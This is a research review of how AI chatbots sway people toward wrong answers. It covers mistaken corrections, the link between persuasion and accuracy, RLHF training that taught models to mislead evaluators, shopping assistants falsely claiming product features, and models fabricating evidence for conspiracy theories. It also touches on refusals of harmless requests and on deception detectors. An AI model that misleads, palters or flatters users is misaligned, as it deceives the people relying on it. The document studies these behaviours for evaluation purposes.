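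Lead author Orson Xu attributes the difference to how people use an explanation. Experts can compare it with what they already know, but for novices it may become part of the evidence. Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The dermatologists who used CORA answered first, but they still gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

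Students may not notice when an AI has made their answers worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

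In ordinary care, bad alerts may be fairly rare. In the randomized trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model corrected clinicians by raising a red alert when it classified something in their notes as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Some of the 42 may have identified a real problem but recommended the wrong response. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, far more often than they faulted the alert.

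### Wrong lessons

Students usually assume they are wrong when a teacher or textbook disagrees with them, and many will probably defer to a classroom chatbot in the same way. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, lists mistaken corrections among the chatbots' failures and calls them "false errors". In its example, a student gives a valid proof that differs from the official solution, and the chatbot insists that the proof is incorrect. The opposite failure is a "missed error", as when a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot replies, "Exactly right, well done."

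The experiments with learners are weaker evidence on this than the medical studies, because they mostly test wrong answers and explanations rather than correct work that a chatbot marks as wrong. Researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and put errors in some of its answers. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2025) reports that most participants struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access. The errors they missed reduced how much they learned and how capable they felt. Learners evidently need a reason to doubt an answer as well as the means to check it.

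A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners notice errors in logic but didn't make them consult other sources more. A version that always expressed uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. The mixed effects make sense, because constant uncertainty doesn't help learners tell which answers to check, so they can only discount all of them, including the right ones.

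Wrong feedback doesn't always reduce learning. In a randomized trial with 12 math problems, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (*When LLMs Hallucinate*, 2025) compared learners who got error-prone feedback from a language model with learners who got none. Learners found the feedback less useful when it had more errors, but their learning gains didn't show the same decline. The researchers suggest that the errors may have made learners think harder about the feedback. That seems most plausible in math, where a learner can find a mistake by working through the steps. Thinking harder would help less with a wrong date in a history lesson.

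### Do sincere errors persuade as well as instructed ones?

None of the studies in this section directly compares sincere errors with instructed ones, but the nearest figures are similar. Doctors gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA's sincere errors contradicted, and students gave up 42% when instructed models argued with them in Jones and colleagues' third experiment. These studies differ in their participants, their questions and how sure people were, so they can't establish which kind of error is more persuasive. But they give no reason to think that people easily spot sincere errors.

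An unintended error might persuade less than a deliberate one because the model can express uncertainty. GPT-3.5 labeled only four of the 20 true headlines false and was unsure about 13, whereas a model instructed to win an argument would probably express less doubt. Researchers who plant errors may also choose convincing ones, as Danry and colleagues did when they selected GPT-3's better explanations.

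On the other hand, an AI's sincere errors tend to occur on questions that people also find hard. Based on figures from Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had not yet seen any advice were right in 473 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (73%), but in only 48 of the 92 where it was wrong (52%). Similarly, the Spanish family doctors often arrived at the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

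On hard questions, fewer people start with the right answer, so a wrong reply does less damage overall. But those who do are probably less sure of it, and Jones and colleagues found that a false argument is more likely to persuade people who are less confident. A sincere error on a hard question will therefore contradict fewer people who are right than an error planted in an easy one, but it may persuade a larger share of those it contradicts.

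A direct comparison between errors a model makes on its own and errors it is instructed to defend would have to use the same questions and wrong answers for both. Researchers could collect questions that one model gets wrong without being told to and a second model gets right. They could then instruct the second model to defend the first model's wrong answers, and show each model's replies to similar groups of people who had already answered correctly. One model might be more persuasive in general, so the researchers would also need to compare how persuasive each model is when it defends right answers.

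## Can a model's persuasive power be tied to the truth?

People often fail to reject false arguments, so it may be easier to change the models than their readers. Ideally, a model would be persuasive only when it is right. How close developers can get to this depends partly on what makes a model persuasive.

### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this question, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. They instructed the models to change people's minds but told them to mislead in only one condition, so most of the false claims were unrequested.

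The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective strategy, telling it to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values moved opinions less than the basic instruction did. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

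The additional claims came at a cost to accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. (A model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.)

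Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of changing the models themselves. One used a reward model, here a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will be most persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
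| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Telling a Llama model to fabricate information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. But the last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people, because asking for more of them didn't make the model more persuasive. This is weak evidence, since the instruction to fabricate hardly changed the model's accuracy. Better evidence comes from all the conditions together, where the researchers found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims.

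The inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy-theory experiments, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". The most persuasive combination of methods produced an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

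If false claims are only a by-product, a model with more accurate evidence available might persuade people without them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave a version of GPT-5.6 the same instruction to use facts and evidence, on 60 of the same issues. It made almost three times as many claims per message as the earlier models had on average, and 95.7% of them were accurate. It still moved opinions by 12.6 points among people who received no special warning. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade and did not test the older models alongside the new one. But the newer result shows that a model can be very persuasive without being inaccurate.

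Most of these political questions have no right answer, so "accurate" describes only the claims supporting a position. A model could make equally accurate claims while arguing for a false conclusion.

### Training on people's approval

A model might also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards replies that people approve of, and people may approve of a wrong answer if the argument for it is convincing enough.

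Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training can make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right. They trained a small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and to argue for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes, with the text in front of them, to decide which answer was right. After the training, the share of the model's wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, although the model was hardly more accurate. In a programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Although nobody had told it to mislead, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

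However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, was never given the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

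Chandna and colleagues restored the full texts for both models and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and had no human evaluators, so they haven't shown that the original effect disappears in general. They also accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in real products. But their result changes what the 2024 experiment is evidence for. Training on approval taught the model to be convincing instead of correct when neither it nor its judge had the facts, whereas being correct was a good way to win approval when both had them.

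Ordinary users are often closer to the first situation, since they may ask about things they can't check. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that had product information the user couldn't see. They compared a small Llama model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the product lacked the feature the user wanted, the model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time after. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

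The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about what was true. By this measure, training had changed what the model told customers much more than its ability to pick the right answer. Nobody had told the model to mislead customers, but it could often have given them the right answer. This kind of error should be easier to prevent than one where the model has the facts wrong.

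### What happens when a model may use only accurate arguments?

Telling a model to be truthful is one of the simplest ways to use what it gets right. In Study 3, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues used the same standard GPT-4o as in Study 2, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. They still assigned it to argue for or against a conspiracy theory.

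Belief rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 11.0 when the model argued against it. In Study 2, the two effects had been about the same size. The instruction therefore made false arguments much weaker but left true ones almost as persuasive.

The researchers had a search-enabled model rate the claims in each conversation from 0 (false) to 100 (true) and counted any claim rated below 40 as clearly false.

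| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory: average rating | Clearly false | Arguing against it: average rating | Clearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, free to invent evidence | 65.0 | 26.5% | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 67.5 | 22.8% | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 85.6 | 5.9% | 89.9 | 4.0% |

In Study 2, the standard model had permission to lie whether it argued for or against the theories, but it made five times as many clearly false claims when it argued for them. Instructing it to be accurate removed most of that difference.

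The case for the theories was weaker partly because the model declined to promote the theory, or argued against it, in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, the model promoted the theory, but its arguments were less persuasive than before.

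A rough calculation separates the two causes. If *x* is the average rise in belief when the model did as instructed, then

0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6,

which gives *x* ≈ 7.9 points. The total drop from Study 2 was about 7 points, from 11.9 to 4.6. Weaker arguments account for about 4 of these and the conversations where the model didn't promote the theory for about 3. The paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to the model's failure to follow instructions, but on these figures the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

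The experiment is limited because the researchers recruited the participants in Studies 2 and 3 separately and did not preregister Study 3, so they had not publicly committed to its analysis in advance. Among conversations in which the model was willing to promote the theory, the advantage for true arguments was only 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). The truth advantage is therefore clear only when the model is free to change sides.

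### True claims that support a false conclusion

Even with the instruction, the model made people somewhat more confident in theories that were nearly all false. It could do so by paltering, which is actively using true statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from lying by omission, where someone fails to mention something relevant.

Suppose a user correctly says that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, and a model replies that the landing was probably faked. As evidence, it says that the photographs show no stars, that the flag appears to ripple, and that NASA can't find the original tapes of the broadcast. All three statements are true, so a fact-checker who checked them one by one would find no errors in the evidence.

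What matters for the conclusion is how strongly each fact favors a fake landing over a real one:

new odds of a fake = old odds × P(fact | fake) / P(fact | real)

A real landing would also produce photographs without stars, because the astronauts set their cameras for a brightly sunlit surface and stars are too faint to appear at those settings. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the lack of stars should hardly change the odds, even if it seems suspicious to someone who expects a real photograph to show them. The other two facts are also weak evidence, since the flag hung from a horizontal rod and had creases from being folded, and copies of the broadcast survive. The model's output also leaves out the 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil that the Apollo missions brought back, which would be very hard to explain if the landings were fake.

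A reader who checks whether a claim is true learns nothing about this ratio or about the evidence the model left out. A reader needs to know something about photography to see why missing stars don't matter, and something about the Apollo program to notice that the argument leaves out the rocks. Readers who know that much are less likely to need protection.

In the earlier studies, accurate claims did little to limit how much the model raised belief in the theories it promoted. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2 when the model promoted a theory.

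Models seem to rely on paltering alone mainly when they can't lie. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, where lying was allowed, 51% of the models' conversations contained false statements and 37% contained misleading ones. But only 1.4% of all conversations, including those with human advisors, contained misleading statements and no false ones. The people and models who labeled the conversations also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, so an automatic check for paltering would be hard to build.

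Persuasion can also work through emphasis. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied models that promoted sponsored books. The models used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest, and added many more caveats to the other books. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common, so a check for false claims would have missed nearly all of this difference in treatment.

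### A model that argued the other way

GPT-5.2 went further than the restricted GPT-4o, even though it wasn't told to be accurate. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues allowed four models to invent evidence and told them to argue for or against the participant's theory. These are the results when the models were told to argue for it.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Clearly false claims | Change in belief |
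|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused the task in another 15.6%. Newer models have replaced all four, but the comparison shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead and that the usual safeguards at the time didn't guarantee that a model would.

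Among the other three models, those that made fewer false claims raised belief more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro also followed the instruction less often. Still, the result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims add little persuasive power of their own.

GPT-5.2's behavior helped because the theories were almost all false. The study can't show whether the model was responding to the evidence on each theory or had a general tendency to argue against conspiracy theories. A model that argued against every conspiracy theory would wrongly correct people who knew about real conspiracies, such as the CIA's LSD tests.

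### Undoing the damage afterwards

A second conversation can reverse the effect of a misleading one. In Study 1, participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked with GPT-4o, which rebutted the first model's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 2, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure of government spraying finished at 10%.

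These corrections had unusual advantages. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. The correcting model received the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions to mislead, and was told to find and rebut the false claims. The correction also came immediately, before people had time to act on what they had heard or tell anyone else.

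When a model makes a sincere error, nobody knows at the time that the answer needs correcting. The user doesn't know that they need a second conversation, and the model will often give the same wrong answer again. A company that later discovers an error could notify the people who received it, as manufacturers do when they recall a product. But this would only work for errors that someone notices, and the company would need records of who received them.

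### What could help when the model is sincerely mistaken?

An instruction to be accurate can't correct an error that the model doesn't detect, such as ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

Methods for detecting deception may have the same weakness. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval. The problems with that model's training make the result hard to generalize, but it is a reason not to assume that a detector for errors a model was told to make will also catch sincere ones.

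Telling users that they are talking to an AI, or that it was instructed to persuade them, doesn't solve the problem either. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 people, a prominent "AI-generated" label had no meaningful effect, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions to persuade them cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. But about 95% of its claims in that group were accurate, so the warning made people resist a chatbot that was mostly right. Disclosing instructions also wouldn't help when a model is wrong by mistake, because there would be no hidden instructions to reveal.

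Having the model search before it disagrees is more promising, since search made chatbots much more accurate in the BBC news tests. The model should search first because once it has settled on an answer, it may look for support instead of checking whether it is right. Wen and colleagues' model picked out passages from the text that seemed to support its wrong answers, which made the answers harder to reject even for evaluators who looked at the text. Search also can't help when it returns the wrong page.

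Showing the source lets the user catch some of those errors. Its date, for example, may show that the chatbot's casualty count is outdated. Verification tools made people more skeptical in Liao and Sundar's experiment. But sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations seem to have done for some dermatologists. A link alone may therefore increase the chatbot's credibility more than it helps the user check the answer. Quoting the exact sentence that contradicts the user would at least make it easier to see whether the source says what the chatbot claims.

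Confidence estimates could help users decide which corrections to check, provided that the estimates vary with how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 corrections. If it gives 80% confidence every time, its estimates are accurate on average but don't help users find the 20 errors. Now suppose it gives 95% confidence for half of its corrections and 65% for the rest, and is right that often in each group. The first 50 would contain 2.5 errors on average and the other 50 would contain 17.5, so a user who checks only the less certain half would examine seven eighths of the errors.

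Some chatbots in earlier studies were closer to the first case. One chatbot for teaching statistics always expressed uncertainty, and the on-device model almost always sounded certain, so neither helped users much in deciding what to check.

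## Do existing tests of pushback count mistaken corrections?

A pushback evaluation can miss mistaken corrections if it includes no cases where the user is right, because the model then has no correct user to contradict. It can also record that a model disagreed without checking whether the claim the model offered instead is true. Most tests end with the model's reply, so they don't measure what a person believes after reading it.

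*Pushback in a Haystack* gave models true statements as well as false ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) questioned models about photographs, first describing an object correctly and then incorrectly. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put false claims inside ordinary writing tasks. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's beliefs changed after they read an AI's reply. The table compares these with three studies from earlier sections. Nobody told any of these models to mislead, so any mistaken corrections were genuine errors.

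| Study | Includes people who are right? | Checks the replacement claim? | Measures people's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | Yes | No | Yes, but only about false statements |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Partly | No |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, but the AI never contradicted them on facts | Not needed, since its facts were always right | Yes |
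| Beigi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, as changes of answer |

Only Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatologists has a yes in every column, but it wasn't designed as a pushback test. The doctors compared their answers with the assistant's, so the study shows how a mistaken correction affects a person, but not how readily a model disputes a user's stated view.

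### What a test of false statements rewards

Suppose a test consists of 100 false statements and its score is the share that a model disputes. A model that calls every statement a common misconception will score 100%. It would also wrongly correct someone who said that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the test would not count that mistake because it includes no true statements.

No company would release that model, but the same flaw can affect a choice between two realistic ones. In an invented example, version A disputes 60% of false claims and 1% of true ones, while version B disputes 75% and 20%. B scores higher on a test made only of false claims. But if users make 1,000 claims and 100 are false, A will make 60 right corrections and 9 mistaken ones, while B will make 75 right corrections and 180 mistaken ones.

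All 300 premises in Chen and colleagues' test are false, and none is paired with a true counterpart. The researchers presented each premise by itself and then inside a task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, it replied that the car reached customers in 2012. But it accepted the 2008 date when they asked for the same description as part of a literature review, in formal prose and with nothing extra.

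GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% when they appeared inside tasks. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 99.0% and 68.3%. The task figures are close to a worst case, because each claim appeared in up to ten differently worded tasks and a single full acceptance counted against the model. In another of the paper's experiments, which apparently used one task per claim, GPT-5.1 fully accepted only 30.0% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4.0%.

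The test also counts a refusal, or a statement that the claim can't be verified, as a correction. A model could therefore get a perfect score by saying in every response that it couldn't verify the claim.

This matters most for the fixes that Chen and colleagues propose. One of them starts with pairs of prompts in which the model corrected a false claim by itself but accepted it inside a task. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activity:

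correction direction = average of (activity for the claim by itself − activity for the claim in a task)

Adding this direction to Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity as it wrote each reply raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2% on 134 claims that the model had previously accepted inside tasks.

Both prompts in every pair contain a false claim, so the direction captures the difference between disputing and complying, but not necessarily the difference between false and true. The method also applies the direction to every request, including those without errors. The results could mean that the direction helped the model act on errors it had detected, or that it made the model more argumentative in general. Qwen's score on a general exam fell from 77.6% to 61.0%, while a Llama model's rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but neither change shows how often the altered models would dispute something true.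 Putting true premises into the same writing tasks would have shown this.

True premises about products released after a model's knowledge cutoff would be especially revealing. The false premises include comparisons of AI models that don't exist, and Qwen3.5-9B was more likely to accept these inside tasks than any other kind of error. A model could avoid such mistakes by disputing every version number it had never seen, but it would then wrongly correct anyone who asked about a real new product, much as ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

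### When is a test of false statements enough?

The main defense of such tests is that they isolate one known failure. Chen and colleagues argue that their comparison is valid even if the premises don't resemble the errors people usually make, because they compare each claim with itself. If an unaltered model corrects a claim presented alone but accepts it inside a task, the task must have made the difference.

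That is a good argument for using the test to find out whether tasks suppress corrections, but a much weaker one for using it to rank models, choose a fix or train a new version, because indiscriminate disagreement can also raise the score. Those uses also require measuring how the same models treat users who are right, under similar conditions. *RPCBench* did this for recommendations.

True premises would help answer even the narrower question. A model that makes fewer corrections inside a task may be failing to act on errors, or it may have become less willing to dispute anything. In the second case, it would probably make fewer mistaken corrections too, so the task would have a benefit as well as a drawback. Chen and colleagues found that the model gave the false words about the same probabilities in both settings. They take this to mean that it still registered the error, but that could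 be true in either case.

### Does a rate of 1% settle the matter?

Ma and colleagues did include true premises. They chose 1,080 photographs and wrote ten questions about an object in each. The first three questions described the object correctly, and the other seven repeated the same wrong description, such as calling a train a bus. They asked 20 models these questions and had two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether each reply corrected the description. Excluding the two models' judgments of their own replies hardly changed those models' correction rates.

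On average, the models corrected about 1% of the correct descriptions. They corrected 56% of errors about what the object was, 41% of errors about features such as color, and 15% of errors about location. So the models were clearly responding to the errors rather than objecting at random.

But a model can achieve a low false-correction rate by rarely correcting anyone. GPT-5 never disputed a correct description, but it corrected only 8% of the wrong ones. The nine models that corrected more than half of the wrong descriptions disputed between 0.9% and 2.6% of the correct ones. The nine that corrected fewer than a third disputed at most 0.7%. In this test, models that corrected people more often usually made more mistaken corrections too, though these remained rare.

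Some of those "mistaken" corrections may have been right. The two judging models didn't see the photographs, so they couldn't tell whether a description marked as correct really was. Most of the tested models also disputed more descriptions in the set of photographs that would later get a wrong color or other feature, although nothing had yet been changed. A few unclear or wrong descriptions in that set could explain this. If so, the more capable models may have higher rates of "mistaken" corrections partly because they noticed flaws in the test.

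The correct descriptions, however, were probably easy to accept. The object was visible in the photograph. An AI model had also written the descriptions before the researchers checked them by hand, so most of the true items showed things that at least one model had already recognized. A model has much less evidence for judging a user's report of this morning's news.

The correct descriptions also always came first, so the test can't show whether catching several of a user's errors makes a model more suspicious of the next thing they say, even if it is true.

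Even a model that corrects only 1 or 2% of correct descriptions can make many mistaken corrections if users are usually right. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 59% of wrong descriptions and 2% of correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 descriptions were wrong, it would make about 29 right corrections and 19 mistaken ones, so two in five of its corrections would be mistaken.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

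A model can also do well on one set of harmless requests and badly on another. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* made up answers to most questions with false premises. As a control, the researchers asked it 150 answerable questions, and it wrongly declined only 0.7% of them. But it refused 18.4% of 310 harmless requests to summarize a text. These were refusals, not mistaken corrections, but someone who had seen only the results for the answerable questions would have thought the model was rarely too cautious.

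The closest available figures for mistaken corrections range from less than 1% to more than 70%.

| Study | What was right | How often the model rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| *RPCBench* | Valid requests for recommendations | 0.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Descriptions of objects in photographs | 1.0% on average |
| DeVerna and colleagues (GPT-3.5) | True political headlines | 20% |
| Beigi and colleagues (models trained to disagree) | Users who corrected the model's own error | 53.3–72.6% |

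The models and tasks differ, but much of the range probably comes from how the researchers chose the true items. If a model contradicts a user who is right only when its own answer is wrong, then

false-correction rate = P(model's own answer is wrong) × P(model sticks to it when the user disagrees).

Beigi and colleagues selected cases in which the model had already answered wrongly, so the probability that it was wrong was 1. With the photographs, that probability was probably close to zero. Suppose a model gets half of all questions wrong and sticks to 60% of those wrong answers. It will contradict 30% of the users who are right, but a test like Beigi and colleagues' would give a rate of 60%. If the model gets only 1% of questions wrong and still sticks to 60% of those answers, it will contradict 0.6% of the users who are right.

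The two tests measure different things, and neither gives a wrong figure. Testing a model on items it gets wrong shows how stubbornly it sticks to its errors, while testing it on a typical sample of users' claims would show how often users encounter the problem. A tester who uses only easy true items learns little about either.

*Pushback in a Haystack* could have provided a harder test. Its statements come from 179 exam questions in each of five languages, on subjects such as medicine, physics and law. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, which gives 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones.

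The true statements matter most for the "Wait a minute" experiment, in which the researchers made replies to 500 requests per model and language begin with that phrase or a translation of it. In English, this raised some models' rate of disagreement with false statements to the rate they reached when asked directly whether a statement was true. The paper graphs the false alarms on true statements but doesn't give the rates in its text, so readers can't easily tell how many mistaken corrections came with the additional correct ones. The exam's answer key also contains errors, so a few of the false alarms may have been justified.

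### Is the replacement claim right?

A model that rejects "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and offers Melbourne instead would pass most of these tests. *Pushback in a Haystack* labels phrases such as "that is false" and "the accurate answer is actually" but doesn't score the answer that follows.

The researchers considered labeling technical content that contradicted a statement, but the annotators couldn't do so reliably because they weren't experts in the subjects. As a result, a reply that clearly announces a correction counts as pushback even if it gets the fact wrong, and a reply that only states the right fact may not count.

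Ma and colleagues gave their judging models the correct description, but told them to count any reply that said the user's description was wrong. If the user called a train a bus, a model that called it a tram would get the same credit as one that recognized the train. Chen and colleagues were stricter when they tested their fixes. Their judge received a note explaining the error, and a reply that replaced one wrong year with another didn't count. However, their results for Qwen3.5-9B also include replies that only expressed some doubt.

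This check is fairly easy when a question has a known answer, since the judge only has to compare the replacement with that answer. Indiscriminate disagreement would also score lower, because the model would get credit only for giving the right answer. But the check can't replace true-premise controls, because a model that accurately corrects every false claim may still invent errors in true ones.

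### What happens to the person?

Wu and colleagues measured beliefs in more detail than the other tests. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI's reply, and then moved the slider again. The slider couldn't stop at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating and calculated

belief shift = *a* × (rating after − rating before),

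where *a* is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A positive shift means that the person moved toward the AI's position.

The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Participants who started out right always read a reply that supported them, so the experiment contains no mistaken corrections. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 320 people recruited because they scored below 50% on the factual claims, which may have removed some of those who resisted the AI most.

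The measure would also work for a mistaken correction. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a true claim, and the AI's false argument reduces this to 30%. The rating falls from +30 to −20, so the belief shift is −1 × (−50) = 50 points. In Wu and colleagues' factual task, a positive shift always meant that the person had moved closer to the truth. Here it would mean that the person had moved away from it, and a reader couldn't distinguish the two cases from the number alone.

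Wu and colleagues also varied how much detail the replies gave and how confident they sounded. Across both tasks, detailed replies in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Very confident replies also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. That complicates Liu and colleagues' finding that words of extreme certainty went with greater persuasion. But the experiment can't show whether an overconfident tone makes people more suspicious of a false factual claim, because the AI never made one.

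In 19.3% of responses, people moved away from the AI's position. The share fell to 12.2% when the researchers measured movement against the position people thought the AI had taken, so part of the apparent resistance was misunderstanding. Researchers who test pushback with human readers should therefore ask them what they think the model said. Otherwise, they may count a misreading as the rejection of a mistaken correction.

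*Pushback in a Haystack* randomly assigned 300 people to four groups. Three groups read replies that disputed a user's statement, and all the statements were false. Even after an outright refutation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. These low figures are bad news because the refutations were correct. It would be reassuring if people were equally unmoved when a model refuted something true, but the study can't show whether they would be.

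The "Wait a minute" prompt made some models dispute true statements without any instruction to mislead. The researchers could measure how persuasive sincere but mistaken corrections are by showing replies like these to people who have already rated the statements.

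## How can a test score correctness and persuasion together?

When a chatbot contradicts someone, that person would like to know how likely the chatbot is to be right. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide, because that figure includes all the questions on which the two of them agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *u*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

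P(model is right | they disagree) = *a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*u*].

The table gives the results for a model that is right 90% of the time.

| How often the user is right | How often they disagree | How often the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |

The same model should win nine in ten arguments with someone who is guessing, but only one in three with someone who knows the subject well. An expert who hears that the model is right nine times in ten and relies on that figure will trust its corrections far too much.

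### What shared errors and confidence change

Errors are rarely independent, since people and models both do worse on hard questions. The model and the user agree on each question that both get wrong, so if their accuracies stay the same, more shared errors mean fewer disagreements. Each loses the same number of wins, so the model's lead, *a* − *u*, does not change. Whoever is more accurate overall therefore wins a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

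With *u* = 0.8 and independent errors, both are wrong on 2% of questions. If that share rises to 6%, the model's chance of being right in a disagreement rises from 69% to 78%. With *u* = 0.95, raising the share from 0.5% to 3% lowers the model's chance of being right from 32% to 22%.

The dermatologists who used CORA fit this pattern. They were right 70.8% of the time, and CORA was right 87.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent of CORA's, CORA would have been the one that was right in 74% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. It was actually right in 171 of those 219 cases, or 78%.

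A user's confidence can also help, because *u* varies between questions. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time is 99% sure of half their answers and 61% sure of the rest, and their accuracy in each group matches their confidence. When a model with 90% accuracy contradicts them, it has only an 8% chance of being right if they were 99% sure, but an 85% chance if they were 61% sure. A user who takes this into account can end up more accurate than the model.

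This only works if people's confidence tracks their accuracy. When Jones and colleagues' participants were at least 90% confident, they were right 55% of the time. At *u* = 0.55, a model with 90% accuracy would be right in 88% of disagreements, so those participants would usually have been right to accept its answer.

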